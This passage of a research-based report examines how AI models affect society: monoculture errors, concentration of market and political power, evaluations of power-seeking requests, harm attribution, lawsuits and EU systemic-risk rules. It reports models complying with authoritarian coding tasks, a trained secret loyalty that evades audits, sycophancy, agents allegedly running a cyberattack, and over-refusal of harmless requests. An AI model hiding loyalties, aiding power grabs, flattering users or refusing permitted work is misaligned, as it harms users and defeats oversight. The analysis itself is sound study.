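The answer depends on whether people combine the models' answers. Compare three models that each fail independently in 10% of cases with three that fail in the same 5%. Someone who consults only one model should prefer the second group, which is wrong half as often. Someone who asks all three and accepts the majority answer does better with the first. At least two of the independent models are wrong in only 2.8% of cases:

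3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Diversity can also protect people who use only one model. If the population is evenly split among the three independent models, most people get the same question wrong only 2.8% of the time. Otherwise, most people have the right answer and may be able to correct the rest. With the identical models, everyone is wrong 5% of the time, and nobody has a reason to object. This benefit would shrink if most people used the same company's model.

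Real models fall between these extremes. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used AI to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have missed out, and if all had used the same model, 75% would have. (Some of the 20% may simply have been unsuitable for the job.)

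They also simulated a market in which each firm could hire only one person. Firms hired the strongest applicants most reliably when they used recent models from different companies. These models shared more errors than randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Firms did worst when they all used one model. In that case, however, applicants who were hired were more likely to get a job they preferred, because the same people received many offers and could choose among them.

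Diversity may sometimes require no loss of accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases. A hospital could use two such models for first and second opinions.

When the more accurate of two models shares more errors with the models already in use, individual scores aren't enough to decide which one to add. Suppose a hospital uses two models that fail on the same 10% of cases, and it can add one more. Model C fails on 8% of cases, all within that 10%, while Model D fails on 12%, all outside it. C has the better score, but adding it would leave 8% of cases that no model gets right, while adding D would leave none. Doctors would still need a way to tell which answer was correct when the models disagreed. If they always followed the majority, adding D wouldn't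 help.

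## Concentration of power

When many people rely on the same model, they may share its errors, and the company that controls it may gain power over them. "Concentration of power" can also refer to a small group using AI to seize political power, or to people in general gradually losing influence because institutions no longer need them.

### How power could become concentrated

**Market power.** A company has market power when it can raise prices or impose conditions without losing many customers, because they have few good alternatives. An AI developer has to pay for chips, data and researchers before it sells anything, and a large developer can spread that cost over many users and products. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites research showing that this pushes the market for general-purpose models toward concentration. Market power can also reinforce itself, because a dominant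 company has the money and the motive to influence the politicians who regulate it.

**Seizure of political power.** Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could allow a few people, or even one, to take over a country. Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could replace them. Leaders might build an AI workforce loyal only to them, or someone might give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people might also gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as weapons development and hacking. Davidson et al. consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects most likely to attempt a coup.

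**Gradual loss of influence.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that requires no plot. People deliberately steer economies and states by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they depend on them. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and labor has a reason to educate them and keep their support. If AI did most of the work, that government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions might also lose business to rivals that moved faster by letting AI decide.

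Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can become less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, though the outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that taxing AI to pay everyone an income could move the problem elsewhere, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

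*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also depend on institutions handing over decisions to AI, which institutions may not do even if AI can make those decisions.

### What tests of a model can show

Model tests are most informative about the seizure of political power, because a tester can ask a model to help with it. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models this way in March 2026, using 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian regimes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

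The differences almost disappeared when Hall presented the request as a routine coding task. The models had to edit software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious, and all five nearly always complied. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. A test that used only direct requests would therefore have made the best models look much safer than they were. (AI judges scored the responses, and Hall had yet to check a sample against human ratings.)

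According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has since used the test to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which did better than earlier versions. But a good score means less if the model has trained on similar questions, so Hall wants testers to keep future scenarios secret.

Most requests that shift power are lawful, such as a request for help winning a promotion that would displace one's boss. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests that involved no illegal or harmful methods. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. In the last group, the refusal rate was 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

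A model with a high refusal rate may be cautious in general rather than resistant to power grabs specifically. The models also refused 20.3% of control requests that shifted no power, such as requests for dark fiction, and those that refused one type of request tended to refuse the others.

Martorell and colleagues also looked for favoritism, which could matter if it recurred over millions of conversations. The models were slightly more willing to help reduce the power of targets in the United States and allied countries than that of targets in China and its allies. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The effect on the real distribution of power is unclear.

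Refusal tests are least informative about the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most. The head of an AI company could have its staff retrain a model to obey, and a test of the public version wouldn't reveal this, as Hall acknowledges. Secret loyalties are also hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a secret loyalty into a model and found that tests of the model's behavior mostly missed it. Detection improved only somewhat when the auditors knew whom the model served.

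Tests give less direct evidence about market power. They can show whether rival models are good enough to replace one another, and the near tie at the top of the GDPval-AA ranking suggests that some are. But a customer who has built software around one model and trained staff to use it may still find it expensive to switch.

As with job losses, tests for a gradual loss of human influence can show which roles AI is able to fill but not whether institutions will give it those roles. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what its users asked. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between this drift and the individual disempowerment they looked for in Claude conversations. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but express values that differ from people's own, important work may increasingly reflect the teams'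 values.

### The same model in different hands

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025 with weights that anyone can download. If the company had kept the weights private and offered the same model only through its own service, V3.2 would still have complied with nearly 80% of Hall's direct requests and scored the same on every other test, because tests measure what a model does and not who controls it.

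DeepSeek would have much more power over its model if the weights were private. It could set the price, refuse customers, watch how people used the model, or withdraw it. With public weights, other companies can run the model and compete on price, and a government can install a copy that DeepSeek can't switch off. DeepSeek also can't take the model away from someone who misuses it, and skilled users can retrain it to refuse less.

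Releasing a model's weights reduces one company's power, but it doesn't necessarily make a seizure of political power less likely, because it gives potential defenders and plotters the same tool, and those with the most chips can make the most use of it. Davidson and colleagues recommend a middle course between secrecy and full release, with AI companies sharing their most advanced systems with several stakeholders and governments buying critical AI from several independent providers.

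### Measuring market concentration

To measure how concentrated a market is, competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. Squaring gives large companies more weight. Compare two hypothetical markets with five companies each:

Even market: 20² + 20² + 20² + 20² + 20² = 2,000

Uneven market: 60² + 10² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 4,000

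The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one company has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same index. This number is 5 for the even market and 2.5 for the uneven one.

US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023. Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for several stages of the AI supply chain, with these results as of July 2026:

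| Stage | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing, by revenue | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

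On these figures, the market for models is the least concentrated stage, although it gets most of the attention. A company that controls an earlier stage could have power over every AI developer, because they all need its product. Antitrust authorities in the United States can do little about many of these bottlenecks because they are in other countries.

The figure for models is also the easiest to misread because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Martorell and colleagues note that OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, while most people use apps such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI's share of use is 59%, as Yu and colleagues estimated, OpenAI alone would contribute 59², or about 3,480, to the index. The market for models may therefore be highly concentrated for the general public even if it is competitive for developers.

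Grouping companies by country changes the result again. Akimitsu found that the index for developers of the most advanced models was around 490 in 2025 when each organization was counted separately. When developers were grouped by country, the index rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in 2026, because almost all of them are now American or Chinese. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released through July. An antitrust authority might see healthy competition in the same data that would worry a government with no major AI developer of its own.

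### Who uses and who owns the computing power

Computing capacity is another measure of concentration, and it includes what companies use for research as well as for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading US developers used at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.62 million.

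If these five were the whole market, the index would be above the US threshold:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

But they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If they used exactly half, each share would be half as large and its square a quarter as large, so together they would add only about 550 to a worldwide index. The worldwide figure is more relevant if other chip owners could realistically compete in building advanced models, and 2,200 is more relevant if they couldn't. The estimates are also uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

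Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google. An index that counts Google and Anthropic as independent companies leaves out the fact that Google supplies Anthropic as well as competing with it.

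### What the index leaves out

A high concentration index doesn't prove that a company is abusing its position or even that it has much market power. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that concentration can rise because the most efficient companies win customers. A low index can be just as misleading if customers can't switch.

The difference between market concentration and dependence matters especially for public bodies. Suppose a government has ten agencies that spend the same amount on AI, and each buys everything from a different supplier. The concentration index for the government's total spending is only 1,000, but every agency depends entirely on one company. If all ten split their spending equally between the same two suppliers, the index would be 5,000, even though each agency would already have an alternative in place. To measure dependence, researchers would need to know how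 much of each agency's essential work relies on its largest supplier and how long it would take to move that work elsewhere.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which is about human rights in the European Union, similarly argues that concentrated power is most troubling when the people affected can't understand a decision, negotiate the conditions, change providers or get a review. Even if another product is on the market, they may not be able to do any of these things.

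A US dispute in early 2026 shows that a supplier's power can be hard to judge even when that power is public knowledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The refusal could be a check on the government's power or an exercise of the company's. How much power it gave Anthropic depended partly on how easily the military could switch to another company's model.

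Market share is also a poor measure of the risk of a coup. A company with 5% of the market could have the world's best hacking model without having shown it to anyone outside the company. That model would have no outside users or revenue, so it would not count towards market share. Evidence about this risk would have to come from inside the company, such as records of who can use unreleased models, who can change their training, and whether anyone else reviews what those people do.

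### Measuring a gradual loss of influence

Unlike market power, people's influence over the institutions around them has no standard measure, so one might object that the loss of this influence is too poorly defined to evaluate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the risk seriously but accepts part of this objection, concluding that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even if researchers consider only military AI.

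The difficulty is partly about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence), but presents it only as conceptual shorthand. Placing a society on the scale requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A single number also doesn't show how influence is distributed. Citizens of a dictatorship might have almost none while their ruler has a great deal, and it isn't obvious what score that country should get.

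Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack outside reference points for judging how well whole institutions serve people. They propose tracking several indicators instead:

- **Economy:** the shares of national income that go to human labor and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are.
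- **Politics:** how complex legislation is, what role AI has in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic processes still influence what governments do.

Some of these would be informative even without an agreed definition. Labor's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so a fall to 40% within a decade would be a striking change. People could still dispute what it meant. If the income went to a few owners of AI companies, they would have gained influence rather than lost it, and the problem would be closer to market power. If AI systems increasingly decided how to invest the income, Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would fit better.

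An indicator can also stay steady while people lose influence. Suppose officials have the final word on every application for a disability benefit, but they approve 98% of an AI system's recommendations. The recommendations may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped reading them. Researchers could tell which by adding mistakes to a sample of recommendations, with safeguards so that no applicant is harmed. Catching 45 of 50 mistakes would show that the officials still have real control, while catching only five would show that their authority is mostly formal.

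Such an experiment addresses one of the main questions Kulveit and colleagues raise, which is how to tell when AI helps people and when it displaces their influence. It also tests the whole office, including its workload, training and the way its software presents recommendations. The same model could leave officials in control at an office with 20 minutes per case and displace them at one with 30 seconds.

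## Italy's ChatGPT ban and the problem of dividing a shared harm

The most direct way to learn what difference one model makes is to remove it for some people and not others. Italy did this in 2023, though not as an experiment. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Programmers elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so researchers could compare them with programmers in Italy. They measured work rather than harm, but the same method could show how much removing a model reduces harm.

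### How the ban affected programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared activity from Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban with activity on the same days a week later. To estimate the ban's effect, they subtracted the change in Austria, France and Spain from the change in Italy.

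Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly fewer routine tasks, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days after the ban, and the quality of their output also rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these programmers down. They cite research in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

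*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian users' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners' productivity had gained most from having ChatGPT.

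Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge the effect, because programmers plan, write, test and revise software over weeks. That could explain why an overall fall appeared only in the longer study, but it doesn't fully explain why beginners did more at first. The two teams also used different comparison countries and measures of output. Neither team could see which programmers had been using ChatGPT. If only 30% of the Italian programmers had used it, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 21% among those who lost access.

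The ban was also easy to get around. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians quickly turned to virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and the newly launched Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues checked for both workarounds and concluded that neither was likely to have changed their results much.

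These workarounds affect measurements of a model's marginal contribution differently. People who reach ChatGPT through a private network make the ban's effect look too small, because they haven't lost access. But when people replace ChatGPT with Claude, that substitution is part of what a researcher wants to measure.

### What happens during outages

Outages provide newer evidence and are far more common than bans. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages and other disruptions at 30 AI and computing providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu then examined automated trading on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public records show when traders release new programs and when those programs trade.

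On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later and seemed to rebound on the third day. Over four days, the total was about 15% lower than usual, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no change to a fall of 31%, so some of the work was probably delayed rather than lost. Programs already running kept trading as usual.

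Wu can't observe which traders use AI or whether they switched providers during an outage. The 15% effect already reflects any switching, but an outage of a few hours leaves little time to set up a new tool. A permanent withdrawal could have a smaller effect because people would have time to adapt.

Studies of outages can also miss lasting effects. Wu cites earlier research in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Harm can last in the same way. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory won't stop believing it during a brief outage.

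Wu also lists several studies of ChatGPT outages and financial markets. In one, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that stock trading fell while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors relied on it.

When one company's models go offline, people can switch to another's, so the outage reveals little about what would happen if every model disappeared. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied knowledge workers who kept diaries during four days without any language models. They couldn't switch, so the study reveals how people depend on AI in general. Failures at cloud companies could provide larger samples, because one failure can take several AI services offline. Comparing them with outages at a single AI company might show how much switching reduces the effect of an outage, although a cloud failure can also disrupt other software people need for their work.

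The Italian figures come from 2023, when ChatGPT had few serious rivals and programmers used AI for much less of their work. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, only 17.6% used a single platform. The sample is small and may not be representative, but it suggests that many people could switch to another chatbot if one became unavailable. Losing any one model may therefore matter less than it did in 2023, but losing all of them would probably matter much more.

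### Sixty units and forty units

Withdrawing a model would prevent much less harm than occurs through it, because many of its users would switch to another model and be harmed there. If models A and B cause 60 and 40 units of harm a year, and 90% of the harm to a withdrawn model's users moves with them to the other, withdrawing A prevents only 6 units a year and withdrawing B only 4.

Without A: 40 + (90% × 60) = 94

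Without B: 60 + (90% × 40) = 96

Withdrawing model A removes 6 units of harm, and withdrawing model B removes 4. These marginal contributions add up to only 10, although the two models together cause 100.

This example assumes that both models do the same harm per use. When they don't, the calculation needs another term:

marginal contribution = direct harm × (1 − share of use that moves × relative harm rate)

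The relative harm rate is the rival's harm per use divided by the withdrawn model's. If B did half as much harm per use as A, withdrawing A would remove 60 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 33 units of harm. If B did 20% more harm per use than A, withdrawing A would add 4.8 units.

Testers can estimate the relative rate by giving both models the same questions, but model-level evaluation can't show how many users would move. The formula also shows why OpenAI's rollback of its sycophantic update could have prevented harm even if nobody stopped using ChatGPT, since users moved to a version that flattered them less.

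### The Shapley value

Marginal contributions leave 90 of the 100 units unassigned. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the full total, originally for sharing the gains of players who cooperate in a game. Applying it to AI models means imagining that they are added to the world one at a time, recording how much harm each one adds, and averaging each model's added harm over every possible order.

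Two models can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it attracts most of the people who would have used B and causes 96 units of harm. Adding B brings the total to 100, so B adds 4. If B comes first, it causes 94 and A adds 6.

A's Shapley value: (96 + 6) ÷ 2 = 51

B's Shapley value: (4 + 94) ÷ 2 = 49

The values are almost equal, even though A is used much more, because either model alone would cause nearly all the harm. The table shows how the results depend on substitution. Shares by use stay at 60 and 40 throughout.

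| Share of use that moves | Marginal contributions of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 50% | 30 and 20 | 55 and 45 |
| 90% | 6 and 4 | 51 and 49 |
| 100% | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |

When nobody switches, all the methods agree. The more easily one model replaces the other, the further apart they get.

Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the total harm. In the earlier cover letter example, the two models wrote 35% and 25% of the letters, and employers stopped reading letters once AI wrote more than half. If a withdrawn model's users wrote their own letters, withdrawing either model would remove the whole harm. Each model's marginal contribution would be 100%, and each Shapley value would be 50%.

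Shapley proved that only his method satisfies all four of these conditions. The shares add up to the total, models that always add the same amount get the same share, and a model that never adds anything gets none. If there are two harms, a model's share of the combined harm is the sum of its shares of each. These conditions sound fair, but the result also depends on what counts as one model. If A and B are perfect substitutes, each gets 50. If A's developer sells the same technology as two models instead of one, each of the three models gets about 33, and the developer's share rises to about 67 even though the harm is the same.

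The method also needs much more information than anyone has. For ten models, a researcher would have to estimate the total harm for each of 1,024 combinations, from no models to all ten, and almost none of those combinations has ever existed.

### Which number to use

A regulator deciding whether to ban only model A should look at its marginal contribution. A ban that removes 6 units of harm may not justify what A's users would lose. Shares by use are better for deciding where to look for injured people, since A's users suffer 60 of the 100 units. The Shapley value suits problems such as dividing the cost of a compensation fund when both developers accept that it must be paid in full.

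None of these figures is simply the true share. In the example, everyone could agree on exactly what would happen with A alone, B alone, both or neither, and still disagree about how to divide the 100 units. More data wouldn't resolve that, because the disagreement is partly about fairness.

A small marginal contribution doesn't justify doing nothing. Each developer could truthfully say that its withdrawal would barely help, but if a regulator accepted this from both, all 100 units would continue. A safety rule that applied to both could remove far more than 10 units, because users couldn't escape it by switching between them.

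### Market-share liability

Courts have faced a version of this problem with drugs. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES, and Sindell couldn't find out whose pills her mother took. Normally she would have lost, because a plaintiff has to connect the injury to a particular defendant.

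The Supreme Court of California let her case go ahead if she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would be liable in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. The court reasoned that over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the amount of harm its own pills had caused.

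This reasoning depends on several conditions. The companies made DES to the same formula, so a pill from one was as dangerous as a pill from another. The plaintiff couldn't identify the maker and wasn't to blame for that. The defendants had sold enough of the DES on the market that the responsible company was probably among them. And the rule dealt only with whose pills caused the injury, so a plaintiff still had to show that DES had caused it.

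AI models don't meet the condition that products be identical, since tests find large differences between them. A court could adjust for this by weighting each company's market share by its model's failure rate. If company A has 60% of use and company B has 40%, but B's model fails twice as often, the weighted shares are 60 and 80 out of 140, or 43% for A and 57% for B. Model tests could supply the failure rates, provided that test failures lead to harm in the same proportion across models.

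Whether the other conditions are met depends on the harm. Someone with delusions usually knows which chatbot they used and may have the logs, so the maker can be identified. An applicant who can't find an entry-level job can't know which models employers used, which looks more like *Sindell*. But market-share liability can't solve the larger problem in that case, which is that the payroll evidence doesn't establish how much of the shortfall is due to AI.

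### The fraction of attributable risk

Climate scientists have a method for estimating how far a general cause contributed to an event. They compare the probability of the event in the world as it is with its probability in a simulated world without human emissions:

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − (probability without the cause ÷ probability with it)

If a heat wave of a certain severity has a 1% chance each year without human emissions and a 4% chance with them, the fraction of the risk attributable to emissions is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 75%. In 2004, Stott, Stone and Allen concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heat wave like Europe's in 2003, which corresponds to a fraction of at least 50%.

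For this to work, researchers have to define the event clearly and credibly estimate how likely it would be without the cause. Climate scientists can do this with physics-based simulations, which they check against more than a century of weather records. Economists have no comparable simulation of a labor market without AI. But an A/B test could supply both probabilities for one version of a chatbot. If 10 in 10,000 users of a new version developed delusions, compared with 7 in 10,000 users of the old one, 30% of the cases among the new version's users would be attributable to the change.

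That figure would be more useful to a government than to an injured person. Across 100 million users, the new version would have caused about 30,000 additional cases. But a plaintiff in a US civil case generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. A 30% chance is not enough without other evidence, such as the chat itself.

The fraction doesn't solve the problem of dividing harm among several models. In the example with 60 and 40 units, comparing the actual world with one that lacks only A gives 1 − 94/100, or 6%, which is the same as A's marginal contribution. Removing both models gives 100%. Climate researchers who want to assign responsibility to one company or country likewise need a further rule, such as dividing responsibility by share of past emissions. That rule is easier to defend for carbon dioxide, because a ton from one company warms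 the planet as much as a ton from another.

### States suing OpenAI alone

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. The complaints describe ChatGPT assisting with violence or suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

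Florida sued in June, and the Oregon Department of Justice announced a $2.035 billion action in November (*AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026).

The causation a state has to prove depends on its legal claim. For deception, it generally has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead consumers, and in most states it can win penalties without proving that anyone was injured. A false statement that a chatbot is safe is still false if rival chatbots are just as dangerous, so it doesn't matter whether users would otherwise have used one of those. Tests of the model can be strong evidence of deception, especially if OpenAI had seen poor results before it said the model was safe.

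The penalties may bear little relation to the harm. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida wants up to $10,000 for each violation. If a court counted every misleading advertisement as a violation, the total penalty would depend on the number of advertisements rather than the number of people hurt.

Florida also accuses OpenAI of negligence, which requires a link to actual injuries. The relevant comparison is usually with a ChatGPT that had reasonable safeguards, rather than with a world without ChatGPT. Florida would need to show that a person would probably have avoided the injury if, for example, the chatbot had challenged a delusion instead of endorsing it. Replaying the conversation with a safer model could show how that model would have replied, but not what the person would have done next. OpenAI would have difficulty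 defending itself by arguing that the person would otherwise have used an equally bad chatbot, because courts usually hold a defendant responsible for an injury it caused even if someone else was about to cause the same one.

Substitution and shared causes matter more for diffuse harms. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states also allege harm to critical thinking. If pupils' reasoning has worsened, several chatbots may have contributed, and so may phones or school closures. No transcript could show how much of the decline is due to ChatGPT.

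Florida's public nuisance claim, which alleges unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, may come closest to addressing such harms. Courts have disagreed about how closely a state must connect one company to a widespread problem. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that promoted lead paint for homes, without requiring proof of whose paint was in which house. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over the opioid crisis. One of its concerns was that the company would pay for a problem involving many other sellers, when its own products made up only about 3% of the state's prescription opioid sales.

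ChatGPT has a far larger share of its market, so that concern carries less weight against OpenAI. Still, the company made a related point in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), calling for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". That is sensible advice for preventing harm if users would switch to less careful rivals, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

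Causation is easiest to establish when a harm has a specific date and a trail of evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint attributes the attack to hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models, so the harm does not need to be divided among developers.

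### Nonprofits suing five developers together

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The case is mainly about catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than gradual harms such as lost jobs, but it raises the same question of how to treat several developers at once.

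Because the nonprofits are asking for an order rather than damages, the court wouldn't have to divide past harm into shares, whether by market-share liability or a Shapley value. The nonprofits still have to show that each defendant is doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including letting AI improve itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The complaint also argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

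Evidence about the industry may not apply to each company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with named incidents that all involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. For the other defendants, the opening relies on general warnings, such as Mark Zuckerberg's statement that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". Inferring that Meta's models break into computers because other companies' models have done so would be another ecological fallacy. Testing each developer's models separately would provide much better evidence.

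Unlike state officials, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, a requirement that California's Unfair Competition Law has imposed on private plaintiffs since 2004. In a case brought by a medical association, the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an advocacy group's losses can include staff time diverted to dealing with the practice. Each nonprofit would therefore need to show that the developers' actions caused its own costs, which is a much narrower claim than that AI endangers humanity.

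Suing the five together partly solves the problem of substitution. Suppose each causes 18 units of harm, other developers together cause 10, and all models do equal harm per use. If a court stopped only one of the five and 90% of its use moved elsewhere, total harm would fall by 1.8 units. If it stopped all five and half of their use moved to the remaining developers, harm would fall by 45 units. An order against the group could thus reduce harm by five times the sum of the five separate reductions, which is 9 units.

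The real effect could be much smaller or larger, because the nonprofits want to block new models rather than withdraw existing ones. The effect would depend on how quickly developers outside the case, including those in China, could build equally dangerous models, and on whether they would be more careful. The companies' own tests can't measure either factor. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims when Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after they filed it.

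## The European Union's duty to assess systemic risk model by model

Lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, but the European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to look for large-scale risks in advance, one model at a time. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce this duty on August 2, 2026.

Developers can comply by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed this chapter, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. Even for signatories, following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

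### The legal definition

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research center, quote the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act. It has three parts:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
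2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through companies that build on the model to the people who use it.

The second and third parts fit population-scale harms well, but the first could exclude many of them. Much less capable models can flatter people too, for example, so sycophancy may not count as a systemic risk in law, even though it is one of the easiest harms to find by testing a model. (A developer's critics could reply that only a very capable model keeps hundreds of millions of people talking to it.)

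Other parts of the Act give more weight to reach. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, part of the law's explanatory introduction, states that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Its examples include harm to democratic processes and economic security. The Commission can also consider user numbers when deciding which models fall under the duty. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

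### Five types of risk and four that everyone must assess

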